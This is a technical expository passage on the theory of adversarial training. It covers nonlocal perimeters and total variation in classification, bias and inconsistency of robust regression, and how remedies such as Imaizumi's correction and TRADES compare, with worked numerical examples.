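The name "perimeter" fits because the counted points lie in a strip of width ε on each side of the boundary. When the strips are narrow, each has probability roughly ε times the length of the boundary times the density of the data there, so dividing by ε leaves a length weighted by density. Suppose inputs are uniform on a unit square, the label is 1 in the left half and 0 in the right half, and the classifier's boundary runs straight down the middle. The two strips have a total probability of 2ε, so the perimeter is 2.

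Unlike an ordinary perimeter, this one is zero for a classifier that gets every label wrong, however long its boundary, because an opponent cannot add to its errors. The penalty also changes with ε. Doubling ε doubles the penalty's weight and widens the strips, whereas doubling λ in ridge regression only doubles the weight on a fixed penalty.

With a finite training set, the perimeter depends only on the training examples, so the boundary can take any shape where no example is nearby. Bungert and colleagues give an example with four points at the corners (±ε, ±ε) of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. Any region that contains the neighbourhoods of the two points with label 1 and avoids the other two neighbourhoods has a robust risk of zero. There are infinitely many such regions, including some with very irregular boundaries.

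### An interval that disappears

Let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let label 1 have probability 0.9 on the interval [0.45, 0.55] and 0.1 elsewhere. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary error, assigns label 1 exactly on the interval and is wrong 10% of the time.

Its boundary consists of the two ends of the interval. At each end, the strip just outside contains correctly classified examples of label 0 with probability 0.9ε, and the strip just inside contains correctly classified examples of label 1 with the same probability. The four strips add 3.6ε, so for ε up to 0.05 the robust risk of keeping the interval is

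$$0.10 + 3.6\,\varepsilon$$

The alternative is to assign label 0 everywhere. The ordinary risk is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and there is no boundary to penalise. Dropping the interval is better once 3.6ε exceeds 0.08, at a radius of about 0.022. The ordinary error then jumps from 10% to 18%.

The interval disappears well before the neighbourhoods become too large to fit inside it, which happens only when ε exceeds the interval's half-width of 0.05. At ε = 0.03, a classifier that keeps the interval is still robustly correct on examples of label 1 between 0.48 and 0.52, which have probability 0.036. But it makes robust errors on all examples of label 0 between 0.42 and 0.58, which have probability 0.064.

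Random noise has a much weaker effect. If training moves each input by a uniformly random amount of at most r, the best prediction at x is label 1 when more than half of the range from x − r to x + r lies in the interval. This is true everywhere inside the interval until r reaches 0.1. The Bayes classifier therefore stays unchanged up to a radius more than four times the one at which the worst case removes the interval.

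Bungert and colleagues point out that random changes to the inputs do not produce a penalty, because a random change can move a misclassified input to the correct side of the boundary and lower the risk. The penalty returns if an opponent may reject any random change that does no harm. For a finite dataset with random jumps between its points, the penalty can then be a weighted sum of differences between the predictions at pairs of points, a quantity also used in graph-based clustering.

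When ε is below 0.022, the interval remains, but moving either end by up to ε in either direction leaves the robust risk unchanged. With ε = 0.01, for example, the intervals [0.45, 0.55] and [0.46, 0.54] both have a robust risk of 0.136. Choosing the shorter one raises the ordinary error from 0.100 to 0.116 and lowers the penalty from 0.036 to 0.020.

Ties like this are common. Bungert and colleagues proved that the union and the intersection of two optimal regions are also optimal, so there is a smallest and a largest optimal region, apart from differences of probability zero. In the example with ε = 0.01, these are [0.46, 0.54] and [0.44, 0.56].

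They also proved that deleting any part of a region too narrow to contain a ball of radius ε does not raise the robust risk. Examples of label 1 in such a part are less than ε from the boundary, so they are robust errors whether or not the part remains. Deleting it can only help nearby examples of label 0. By the same argument, filling equally narrow gaps does not raise the risk either. Using these two operations, Bungert and colleagues showed that when straight-line distance defines the neighbourhood, at least one optimal region has a boundary without corners. Robust training on the 0-1 loss does not require such a boundary, however, as the four-point example shows.

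### From regions to scores

Regions are awkward to optimise because there is nothing halfway between label 0 and label 1. Suppose instead that the model gives each input a score u(x) between 0 and 1, and the loss is the absolute error |u(x) − y|. For a function that takes only the values 0 and 1, this is the 0-1 loss. The worst loss for an example of label 0 is the highest score in its neighbourhood N(x), and for an example of label 1 it is one minus the lowest. Subtracting the ordinary loss leaves ε times

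$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1_{y=0}\big(\sup_{N(x)} u - u(x)\big) + \mathbf 1_{y=1}\big(u(x)-\inf_{N(x)} u\big)\Big]$$

where the symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 otherwise. Bungert and colleagues call this a nonlocal total variation. Ordinary total variation adds up how much a function rises and falls, and engineers have long used it as a penalty when removing noise from images.

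The total variation of a score is the perimeter of its level sets, added up over all thresholds t:

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(\{u\ge t\})\,dt$$

In the interval example, let u be 0.7 on the interval and 0.2 elsewhere. For thresholds t up to 0.2, the region where u ≥ t is the whole line segment, which has no boundary. For thresholds between 0.2 and 0.7, the region is the interval, which has a perimeter of 3.6. Above 0.7, the region is empty. The total variation is therefore 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8.

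The ordinary absolute error splits over thresholds in the same way, so the robust loss of a score is the average robust risk of the classifiers obtained by thresholding it. With ε = 0.01, this average is 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.136 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.286. An average cannot be lower than its lowest member, so no score does better than the best region. If a score is optimal, almost every threshold turns it into an optimal classifier.

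This makes the problem over scores an exact convex relaxation of the problem over regions. The two problems have the same minimum, and because the relaxation is convex, each of its local minima is also a global minimum. When a neural network computes the scores, the problem is still convex in the scores but generally not in the network's parameters.

*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) describes the same penalty from the opponent's side. The highest score in a neighbourhood equals the highest average score under any probability distribution on that neighbourhood, since the average is largest when all the probability is on the highest point. The opponent can therefore choose a random walk, a rule that moves each input to a random point within distance ε. For a fixed walk, the penalty is linear in the score, and the total variation is the maximum over all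 walks.

For continuous scores, the walks that attain this maximum determine all the subgradients of the total variation, which are the valid slopes at a kink. If two points in a neighbourhood tie for the highest score, a walk may go to either or divide its probability between them. Latorre and colleagues average gradients to address the same difficulty in the parameters of a network, and Bungert and Schmitt think a unique worst input is too strong an assumption for most applications. Duality for ordinary total variation led to image-denoising algorithms with proofs of convergence. Bungert and Schmitt hope for something similar in robust training and call their result a first step.

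### As the radius shrinks to zero

If the data densities vary continuously, the nonlocal perimeter approaches an ordinary weighted length (or surface area, in higher dimensions) as ε goes to zero:

$$\mathrm{Per}(A) = \int_{\partial A} \big(\rho_0(x)+\rho_1(x)\big)\,dS(x)$$

Here ∂A is the boundary of A, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the densities of inputs with labels 0 and 1, so their sum is the density of all inputs. The formula applies to neighbourhoods defined by straight-line distance. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2024) proves the result using a form of convergence designed for minimisation problems. Under mild further conditions, this convergence ensures that minimisers of the approximating problems approach minimisers of the limiting problem.

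The penalty in the robust risk is ε times the perimeter, so it vanishes as ε goes to zero, and the solutions approach a Bayes classifier. If there is only one Bayes classifier, *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far the robust boundary lies from it at a given radius. If there are several, even a tiny penalty can determine which one the solutions approach. Bungert and Stinson proved that, under a condition on the data, robust training selects one with the smallest weighted perimeter.

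Suppose label 0 is more likely when x is below 0.4, label 1 is more likely when x is above 0.6, and the two labels are equally likely in between. Any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a Bayes classifier, and so does a rule that switches between the labels many times in this zone. These classifiers all have the same ordinary risk, but each switch adds about ε times the density of inputs at that point to the robust risk. Minimising the robust risk therefore selects a classifier that switches once, where inputs are rarest in the zone. If the density is 1.2 at x = 0.4 and falls to a minimum of 0.5 at x = 0.5, the selected cut-off is 0.5.

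The theorem requires a sequence of regions whose nonlocal perimeters approach the limiting perimeter and whose difference from the selected Bayes classifier's region shrinks faster than ε. A smooth boundary and continuous densities guarantee that such a sequence exists. If both densities jump at the boundary, the condition can fail.

Both densities jump in the interval example. The nonlocal perimeter of [0.45, 0.55] is 3.6 at every small radius, but Bungert and Stinson's formula for jumps gives a limiting perimeter of 2. The lower value comes from slightly different intervals, such as the one with both ends moved inwards by ε. That interval has perimeter 2, but moving the ends adds 1.6ε to the ordinary risk, so the robust risk does not fall.

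One of Bungert and Stinson's examples shows that the jumps can affect which Bayes classifier is selected. Inputs lie between −2 and 2, and every cut-off from −1 to 1 gives a Bayes classifier. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 for a cut-off at −1 and 4/16 for all the others, so they single out −1. But a direct calculation at a small radius ε > 0 gives a robust risk of (4 + 5ε)/16 for a cut-off at −1 and (4 + 4ε)/16 for a cut-off at 0. The cut-off at 0 therefore has the lower robust risk at every small positive radius, and the selection theorem does not apply to this example.

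### Selection in two-layer networks

The results so far allow regions of any shape. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection effect to a parametric model trained on finite data. The networks have one hidden layer with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Training minimises the sum of the average loss, ε times the nonlocal total variation on the training set, and λ times a weight-decay term.

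They let the number of examples n and the number of hidden units grow while ε and λ shrink to zero at the same rate, with λ/ε approaching a constant α. The radius has to shrink more slowly than about one over the square root of either number. One permitted choice is n hidden units with ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which for a million examples means a million hidden units and a radius of 0.01. Lunk and colleagues proved that the trained networks then have a subsequence that converges to a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such functions, the limit has the smallest value of

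$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\big(\rho_0(x)+\rho_1(x)\big)\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The first term is the average steepness of f, measured in the dual norm. The second contains the Barron semi-norm, which is the smallest weight-decay penalty among networks of this kind that represent f, including infinitely wide ones.

For ℓ∞ neighbourhoods the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm. Penalising it favours gradients with few non-zero entries, just as it sets some coefficients of a linear model to zero. Lunk and colleagues use this to explain why saliency maps, which highlight the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive, tend to highlight fewer pixels after robust training.

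The choice among functions matters only when several share the lowest expected loss. With cross-entropy, there is at most one such function, which gives the log-odds of the label at each input. With absolute error, there can be several if the two labels are equally likely throughout some zone. Without such a zone, the best function usually has to jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary between the classes. The theorem then does not apply, because it assumes that some function with a finite Barron semi-norm attains the minimum, and such functions cannot jump.

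The experiments support the effect on gradients more broadly. Lunk and colleagues measured the input gradients of deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Robust training lowered the gradients' average ℓ1 norm and brought more of their entries close to zero, even at small radii where accuracy stayed near that of ordinary training. Neither weight decay nor training with ℓ2 neighbourhoods made the gradients sparser on a second measure, which suggests that the sparsity comes from the ℓ∞ neighbourhood. These networks are much deeper than those in the theorem, and the radii were fixed, so the experiments do not test the limit.

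### What carries over to trained networks

The perimeter identity holds for any classifier, including a trained network. The classifier's robust error is its ordinary error plus the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its boundary. The results about optimal regions also assume a search over all measurable sets, which include practically any region one could describe. Training searches only the regions that a particular network can represent, and it may stop before finding the best one. In the interval example, a small network might be unable to represent the interval, and a larger one might keep it at radii above 0.022 because the gradient steps never remove it.

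The unrestricted optimum still gives a lower limit for every network. Bungert and colleagues show how to calculate it using optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. For a finite training set, this amounts to forming as many pairs as possible of examples that have different labels and lie less than 2ε apart, using each example at most once. The neighbourhoods of the two examples in a pair overlap, and a classifier can give an input in the overlap only one label, so it makes a robust error on at least one of them. The lowest possible robust training error is the number of pairs divided by the number of examples. If 1,000 examples yield at most 30 pairs, no classifier can have a robust training error below 3%.

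The 0-1 loss has zero gradient almost everywhere, so training also replaces it with a surrogate such as cross-entropy. The difference between the worst loss and the ordinary loss is then no longer a perimeter. Bungert and colleagues note that for cross-entropy this difference resembles their total variation applied to the logarithm of the score, and that the problem over scores may no longer match the problem over regions.

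The earlier training points (0, 0) and (1, 1) show why. With a radius of 0.6 their neighbourhoods overlap, and a score v in the overlap is compared with both labels. The absolute errors are v and 1 − v, which average 1/2 whatever v is, so rounding the score to 0 or 1 leaves the average unchanged. The cross-entropies are −ln(1 − v) and −ln v. Their average is lowest at v = 1/2, where it is 0.69, and it is infinite at 0 and 1, so rounding does not preserve the optimum under cross-entropy.

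Some results cover other losses. According to Morris and colleagues, Frank and Niles-Weed developed a theory of when robust training with surrogate losses has a solution, and Awasthi and colleagues studied whether minimising a surrogate also minimises the robust 0-1 loss. For the original robust training with a general loss, Lunk and colleagues expect the small-radius penalty to be the average dual norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, but they have not proved that training selects its solutions this way. Bungert and colleagues obtained a similar decomposition for regression with absolute error, but the extra term depends on the responses and has no obvious meaning as a perimeter.

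With more than two classes, the counting argument still works. An example adds to the penalty if the classifier gets it right but gives a different label to some input less than ε away. If f_c(x) is the score for class c, the total variation becomes

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[f_y(x) - \inf_{N(x)} f_y\Big]$$

where y is the correct class. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim proved that optimal multiclass classifiers exist, and they also rewrote the problem as a form of optimal transport that involves all the class distributions at once. Lunk and colleagues expect their selection result to extend to several classes, but this would require new approximation and generalisation bounds for networks with several outputs. The geometry is also harder, because three or more regions can meet at a point. Morris and colleagues hope that their estimates for boundaries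 with corners will help with these junctions.

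## Regression: the case that a single response biases the fit

Robust ERM uses the same observed response for every input in a neighbourhood. This is often harmless in image classification, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a small change to its pixels. In regression, the true response usually varies within a neighbourhood, and each observed response also contains noise. Critics argue that a single response is therefore the wrong target for the whole neighbourhood, and that the predictions can stay wrong however much data there is.

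The goal is to recover the regression function, the mean response at each input. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives a condition under which the fixed response does not bias the fit, which is that the regression function is constant over every neighbourhood. Its robust loss then equals its ordinary loss, which is the lowest of any function. Since a robust loss is never below the ordinary one, the regression function also minimises the robust loss. With unlimited data, ordinary and robust training therefore both recover it, even from noisy responses.

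The condition is strict because, if the inputs fill an interval, their neighbourhoods overlap, and a function that is constant on each neighbourhood is constant everywhere. It suits inputs that fall into well-separated clusters, or changes known in advance to be harmless.

### A slope that more data does not correct

Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent and standard normal. The model predicts sX, so the correct slope is s = 1. With a radius of 0.1, an opponent can move the prediction by 0.1s in either direction, and by the dual-norm identity the expected worst loss is

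$$\mathbb{E}\big(|Y-sX| + 0.1\,s\big)^2 = 1+(1-s)^2 + 0.16\,s\sqrt{1+(1-s)^2} + 0.01\,s^2$$

for positive s. The minimum is at s ≈ 0.917. This is the population objective, so collecting more examples only brings the fitted slope closer to 0.917.

At the correct slope, the ordinary loss is 1.000 and the worst-case loss is 1.170. At a slope of 0.917, they are 1.007 and 1.162. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) calls these quantities the standard and adversarial risk, and derives asymptotically exact formulas for both in linear regression.

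The bias comes from the noise. Even at the correct slope, the response lies above or below the prediction by about 0.8 on average, and the opponent always pushes the prediction farther from the response. A flatter line reduces how far the opponent can move the prediction. The best slope is 0.957 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.837 when the standard deviation is 2. With no noise, the best slope stays at exactly 1 for any radius up to about 0.80, because linear models keep an exact fit below a threshold radius.

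The bias is roughly proportional to the radius, so a radius of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.992. For a fixed radius, the bias matters more in larger samples, because the standard error of the ordinary least squares slope is about 1/√n. This falls below the bias of 0.083 once there are more than about 145 examples. If the radius shrinks faster than 1/√n, the bias becomes negligible compared with the sampling error.

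*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) shows that a two-step, adaptive version of the method gives asymptotically unbiased estimates when the radius is proportional to n^(−γ), with γ between 1/2 and 1. The estimates also vary less than those of ordinary ERM when some of the true coefficients are zero. With ten uncorrelated covariates of unit variance, of which only three affect the response, the total asymptotic variance is 3σ² instead of 10σ², where σ² is the noise variance. The shrinkage that Ribeiro and colleagues compared with ridge regression and lasso can therefore improve the estimates if the radius falls as the sample size grows.

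### Inconsistency at a fixed radius

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true regression function as the sample grows. Imaizumi proved that ordinary adversarial training can be inconsistent in nonparametric regression, where the function may have any sufficiently smooth shape. For samples of three or more, there is a combination of input distribution, true function, noise and perturbation radius for which the mean squared error stays above a positive constant with probability at least one half.

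The proof uses a single example. The first covariate is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and all the others are 0.5. The true function is −1 when the first covariate is below 0.4, rises linearly to 1 at 0.6, and stays at 1 above that. The noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.5.

The neighbourhoods then run from 0 to 0.8 and from 0.2 to 1 in the first covariate, and both training inputs lie in the overlap. The opponent can move any example to any point there. Each example therefore counts the worst prediction in the overlap, and any variation among these predictions raises the average loss. The best choice is a single value v, the mean of all the responses, which is close to 0. The true values are −1 and 1, so the mean squared error is

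$$\tfrac12 (v+1)^2 + \tfrac12 (v-1)^2 = 1+v^2,$$

which is at least 1 for every sample. A network cannot avoid the problem by being larger, because the objective itself prefers the constant.

This example depends on the large radius. The two inputs are 0.4 apart, so with a radius below 0.2 their neighbourhoods do not overlap, and robust ERM recovers −1 and 1 as the data grow. With a radius between 0.2 and 0.4, the overlap lies strictly between the two inputs. The objective fixes the prediction in the overlap but not at the inputs, so some minimisers are correct at both inputs and others are not. With a radius of 0.4 or more, every minimiser gives the wrong answer.

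The proposition shows that one bad case exists, at a radius that does not shrink with n. This is narrower than Imaizumi's conclusion that ordinary adversarial training is not consistent in regression. The proposition's two-point distribution also violates an assumption behind the paper's positive results, that the inputs have a density bounded away from zero. The slope example is better evidence that the bias is a practical concern, because its inputs have a density, the radius is small and the model can represent the correct line.

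### Changing the response along with the input

If the response is wrong for the changed input, one remedy is to change the response too. Imaizumi first computes a preliminary estimate Ŷ of the regression function by another method, such as averaging the responses of the nearest training inputs. The network f then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(\hat Y(x')-f(x')\big)^2$$

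In the house-price example, the prediction for 105 square metres now has to match an estimated price for that size, not the price of the 100-square-metre house.

The maximum is used here to control large errors that ordinary least squares can miss. Least squares controls a network's average error, so the network can still be badly wrong in a narrow spike between training inputs. The corrected objective compares f with Ŷ throughout every neighbourhood. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the radius is 1/8, the point where the gap between f and Ŷ is largest lies in the neighbourhoods of at least an eighth of all possible inputs, so the largest squared gap is at most eight times the expected worst squared gap within a neighbourhood.

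Imaizumi used this argument to bound the largest error anywhere in the input space. Let d be the number of covariates and β the smoothness of the true function, where β = 1 means roughly that its slope is bounded and higher values mean that it has more well-behaved derivatives. If Ŷ converges fast enough, the expected square of the largest error shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, at the rate

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

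No estimator can do better than this over the whole class of functions. With β = 1, eight times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of 4 when there is one covariate, but only by a factor of 1.6 when there are seven.

The radius can stay fixed, but it affects the constant. With seven covariates, the factor of eight becomes 8⁷, or about two million, and the part of the bound that comes from Ŷ contains the square of this factor. The theorem also requires that Ŷ already converge everywhere at the optimal rate. If the network can represent Ŷ exactly, the minimum loss is zero and the network reproduces Ŷ. The correction removes the bias by making the robust step copy a good estimate accurately, and the result is no flatter than that estimate.

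Imaizumi's simulations used functions of one, two and seven covariates, 400 to 1,600 examples, three noise levels and a radius of 1/8. The preliminary estimate averaged the responses of the three nearest examples. In nearly all cases, the largest error of the corrected network fell steadily as the sample grew. Least squares improved more slowly or not at all. Ordinary adversarial training sometimes matched the corrected version and sometimes did worse, depending on the true function, so the bias is more serious for some functions than for others. The simulations did not include the nearest-neighbour estimate on its own, so it is unclear how much the network improved on it.

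Related corrections exist for classifiers. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) accepts that the most likely class should stay the same within a neighbourhood, but objects that the usual loss also penalises changes in the class probabilities. If the true probability of "dog" is 0.9 for one image and 0.7 for a blurrier one nearby, the right label is "dog" for both, yet training pushes the two predicted probabilities together. The paper calls this an "overcorrection towards smoothness" and proposes that predictions should follow the true probabilities as the input changes.

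Robust self-training, described in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), is only a partial remedy. It trains an ordinary model first and uses that model's predictions as targets for extra, unlabelled inputs. It then trains the robust model to match each target both at the unlabelled input and at the worst point nearby. This replaces a noisy response with an estimate, but the target at the nearby point is still the estimate for the unchanged input. In the slope example that would be enough, because robust training with the noise-free target X gives a slope of 1.

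### TRADES

Another way to keep noise out of the worst case is to compare the model with itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, did this with TRADES. For squared loss, its objective for one example is

$$\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x')-f(x_i)\big)^2$$

The factor 1/λ weights the second term. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for classifiers. They bounded the ordinary error and the boundary penalty separately, using losses that a gradient method can minimise.

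In the slope example, the second term is ε²s²/λ regardless of the noise, so TRADES becomes ridge regression and the best slope is 1/(1 + ε²/λ). The table compares the slopes for a radius of 0.1 and unlimited data.

| Standard deviation of noise | Robust ERM | TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | Imaizumi's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.943 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.943 | 1 |
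| 1 | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.943 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.837 | 0.990 | 0.943 | 1 |

TRADES removes the interaction with noise but still flattens the line, even on noiseless data, where robust ERM leaves the slope unchanged. Any penalty on variation pulls the fit away from a true function that varies, so a single response is not the only source of bias.

PGD cannot start the inner search at the original input, because the two predictions being compared are identical there and the gradient of their difference is zero. Zhang and colleagues start from a tiny random displacement instead. The second term contains no response, so it also applies to unlabelled inputs.

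The experimental results are now of historical interest. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.031, about 8/255, TRADES with 1/λ = 1 reached 88.64% accuracy on unmodified images and 49.14% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Raising 1/λ to 6 lowered accuracy on unmodified images to 84.92% and raised accuracy under PGD to 56.61%. On MNIST, the two methods had almost the same robust accuracy, 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for Mądry and colleagues' network. A version of TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which received about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

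These results show that comparing the model with itself worked well for image classifiers, but they provide little evidence about bias in regression because most image labels contain little noise.

### The best possible rate

How accurate can any method be when the inputs at prediction time may change by up to ε? Peng and Yang answered this for a risk that compares the prediction at the changed input with the true function at the original one. They considered the best estimator for the hardest function of a given smoothness. Up to constant factors, its expected squared error is

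$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

The first term reflects how much a function of smoothness β can change over a distance ε, and more data does not reduce it. The second term is the ordinary rate, which would apply without an opponent.

The two terms are equal at a critical radius of n^(−1/(2β+d)) for β up to 1 and n^(−β/(2β+d)) for larger β. Below this radius, the opponent does not change the rate. With a million examples, one covariate and constant factors set to 1, the critical radius is 0.001 for β = 1/2, 0.01 for β = 1 and 0.004 for β = 2. The radius rises up to β = 1 because smoother functions change less over short distances. Beyond β = 1, more smoothness no longer reduces this change, since even a very smooth function can have a slope, but the ordinary error keeps falling, so a smaller attack becomes noticeable. With seven covariates and β = 1, the critical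 radius is about 0.2 because the ordinary error is so large.

Peng and Yang attain the rate with local polynomials, not adversarial training. They divide the input space into a grid and, for each cell, fit a polynomial to the training examples whose distance from the cell's centre is at most the bandwidth. They use that polynomial throughout the cell. The bandwidth is the usual one for small attacks, and is proportional to ε once ε exceeds the usual bandwidth. A second version chooses the bandwidth from the data and requires neither β nor ε. Its rate is worse by at most a logarithmic factor.

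An estimator can do this without knowing ε because the error under attack comes from the estimator's error at the changed input and from the change in the true function between the original and changed inputs. No estimator can influence the second source, so it is enough to estimate the function accurately at the worst point of each neighbourhood, which a low average error does not guarantee.

Peng and Yang left open whether adversarial training attains the same rate, and no later work seems to have settled it. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) had already given a partial answer. It proves that, for networks with more parameters than data, infinitely many global minimisers of the robust training loss have near-optimal ordinary error if the radius is small enough. Under further conditions on the radius, infinitely many also have robust errors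 of the best possible order. Other minimisers may do badly, and the result does not show which ones training finds.

The bias in the slope example does not rule out the optimal rate either. Under Peng and Yang's risk, the correct slope has an error of 0.01 at radius 0.1, and the slope of 0.917 has an error of 0.027. The ratio of the two errors stays near 3 at smaller radii, so both shrink in proportion to ε². Minimax rates leave out constant factors, so a method with this bias can have the same rate as one without it.

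### The reply from the guarantee

People who train for a worst-case guarantee can accept all these calculations and still deny that they reveal an error, because their goal is a low worst-case loss, not recovering the regression function. The slope of 0.917 has a lower worst-case loss than the slope of 1.

A theorem about the largest error supports them. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, asked which predictor is best when the true function f is known exactly but the inputs may change. The answer is generally not f. It is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values of f that the original input could have had:

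$$f^*(x') = \tfrac12\Big[\sup_{\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon} f(x) + \inf_{\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon} f(x)\Big]$$

For f(x) = |x| and a radius of 0.1, an observed input of 0 may have come from anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, where f ranges from 0 to 0.1. Predicting 0.05 limits the error to 0.05, while predicting f(0) = 0 risks an error of 0.1.

The same formula leads to a different interpretation of Imaizumi's counterexample. With a radius of 0.5, an observed value of 0.3 may have come from an input where the true function is −1 or from one where it is 1. The midpoint is 0, which robust ERM also approaches as the data grow. This limit makes robust ERM inconsistent as an estimator of the regression function, but no other prediction has a smaller worst-case error.

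The midpoint also gives a practical method, which is to estimate f in the ordinary way and then predict the midpoint of the estimate's highest and lowest values in the neighbourhood. Peng and Yang proved that this method's expected largest error is at most the original estimate's expected largest error plus the unavoidable error of the ideal predictor. If the original estimate is the best possible without attacks, no method can improve on this bound by more than a factor of two for the hardest function in the class.

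The strength of the reply depends on what a change to the input represents. If someone types 95 square metres for a house that measures 100, the price is still that of the 100-square-metre house, so holding the response fixed is correct. If 95 square metres describes a different house, its price is probably lower, so Imaizumi's correction has the better target.

The bias also depends on what the opponent knows. Robust ERM lets the opponent see the response, noise included, before choosing the change. Peng and Yang's risk assumes an opponent who knows the regression function but not the noise. The best slope against that opponent in the example is exactly 1, with an expected loss of 1.01, so the whole bias comes from letting the opponent see the noise. An opponent who sees the response is realistic for image classification, because someone who alters a photograph usually knows what it shows.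 It is less realistic for a forecast, such as predicting the price of a house before it is sold.

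## Deep networks: whether the function becomes flatter, and where

What the worst case adds to the ordinary loss is known exactly for linear models and for the 0-1 loss, but no exact formula is known for a deep network trained with cross-entropy. When the radius is small, though, the added term is approximately a penalty on the steepness of the loss, so the smoothing interpretation can be tested. If it is right, adversarial training should make a network measurably flatter around the data, and penalising steepness directly should give much the same robustness without a search for bad inputs.

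### The slope of the loss

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ, and over all changes of size at most ε this is at most ε times the dual norm of g. Therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \;\approx\; L(\theta,x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_*$$

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, point out that a single step, which under the ℓ∞ norm is the FGSM step, reaches the maximum of the linear approximation. To first order, training on FGSM examples is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the average steepness of the loss at the training inputs, which they call a total variation penalty. Bungert and colleagues' nonlocal total variation is similar, but it uses the actual change in the score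 within the radius instead of a slope.

For example, if a classifier has one covariate, a score of 2x for the correct class and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−2x)), then at x = 1 the loss is 0.127 and its slope is −0.238. With a radius of 0.1, the formula gives a worst loss of 0.151, and the true value is 0.153. With a radius of 0.5, it gives 0.25, but the true value is 0.31.

The penalty depends on how well the model fits the example. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, write it for cross-entropy as

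$$\frac{\varepsilon}{p}\,\|\nabla_x p\|_*$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The same steepness in p therefore costs nine times as much at an example with p = 0.1 as at one with p = 0.9.

### When the gradient is zero

The linear estimate of the worst loss can miss the entire increase. Suppose a regression model predicts f(x) = 1 + 3x and one training example is (0, 1). The model fits this example exactly, and if the input moves to x while the label stays at 1, the squared loss is 9x². The gradient of this loss is zero at x = 0, so the linear estimate is zero for every radius. With a radius of 0.1, the true worst loss is 0.09.

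This happens at every exact fit with squared loss. The gradient of the loss is twice the error times the gradient of f, so it is zero when the error is zero, however steep f is. If the slope were 300 instead of 3, the linear estimate would still be zero and the worst loss would be 900.

The next term in the expansion corrects this:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \approx L(\theta,x,y) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

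The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along a set of perpendicular directions. If the gradient is zero and the neighbourhood uses the ℓ2 norm, the worst change follows the direction with the largest eigenvalue λ and adds ½ε²λ to the loss, provided λ is positive. In the regression example λ is 18, so the loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 18 = 0.09, which is the correct value. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, derive the same term by assuming that each training input is at a local minimum of the loss, and conclude that adversarial training implicitly penalises curvature.

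Curvature also matters when the gradient is not zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, treat the loss as quadratic and ask how far an input must move before the loss rises by c, the amount that causes an error. If the largest eigenvalue is ν, the distance is at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

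With a gradient of length 1 and c = 1, the distance is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

This is compatible with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, although the two seem to conflict. A linear function is vulnerable only if its slope is large, and robust training can reduce the slope and the curvature together.

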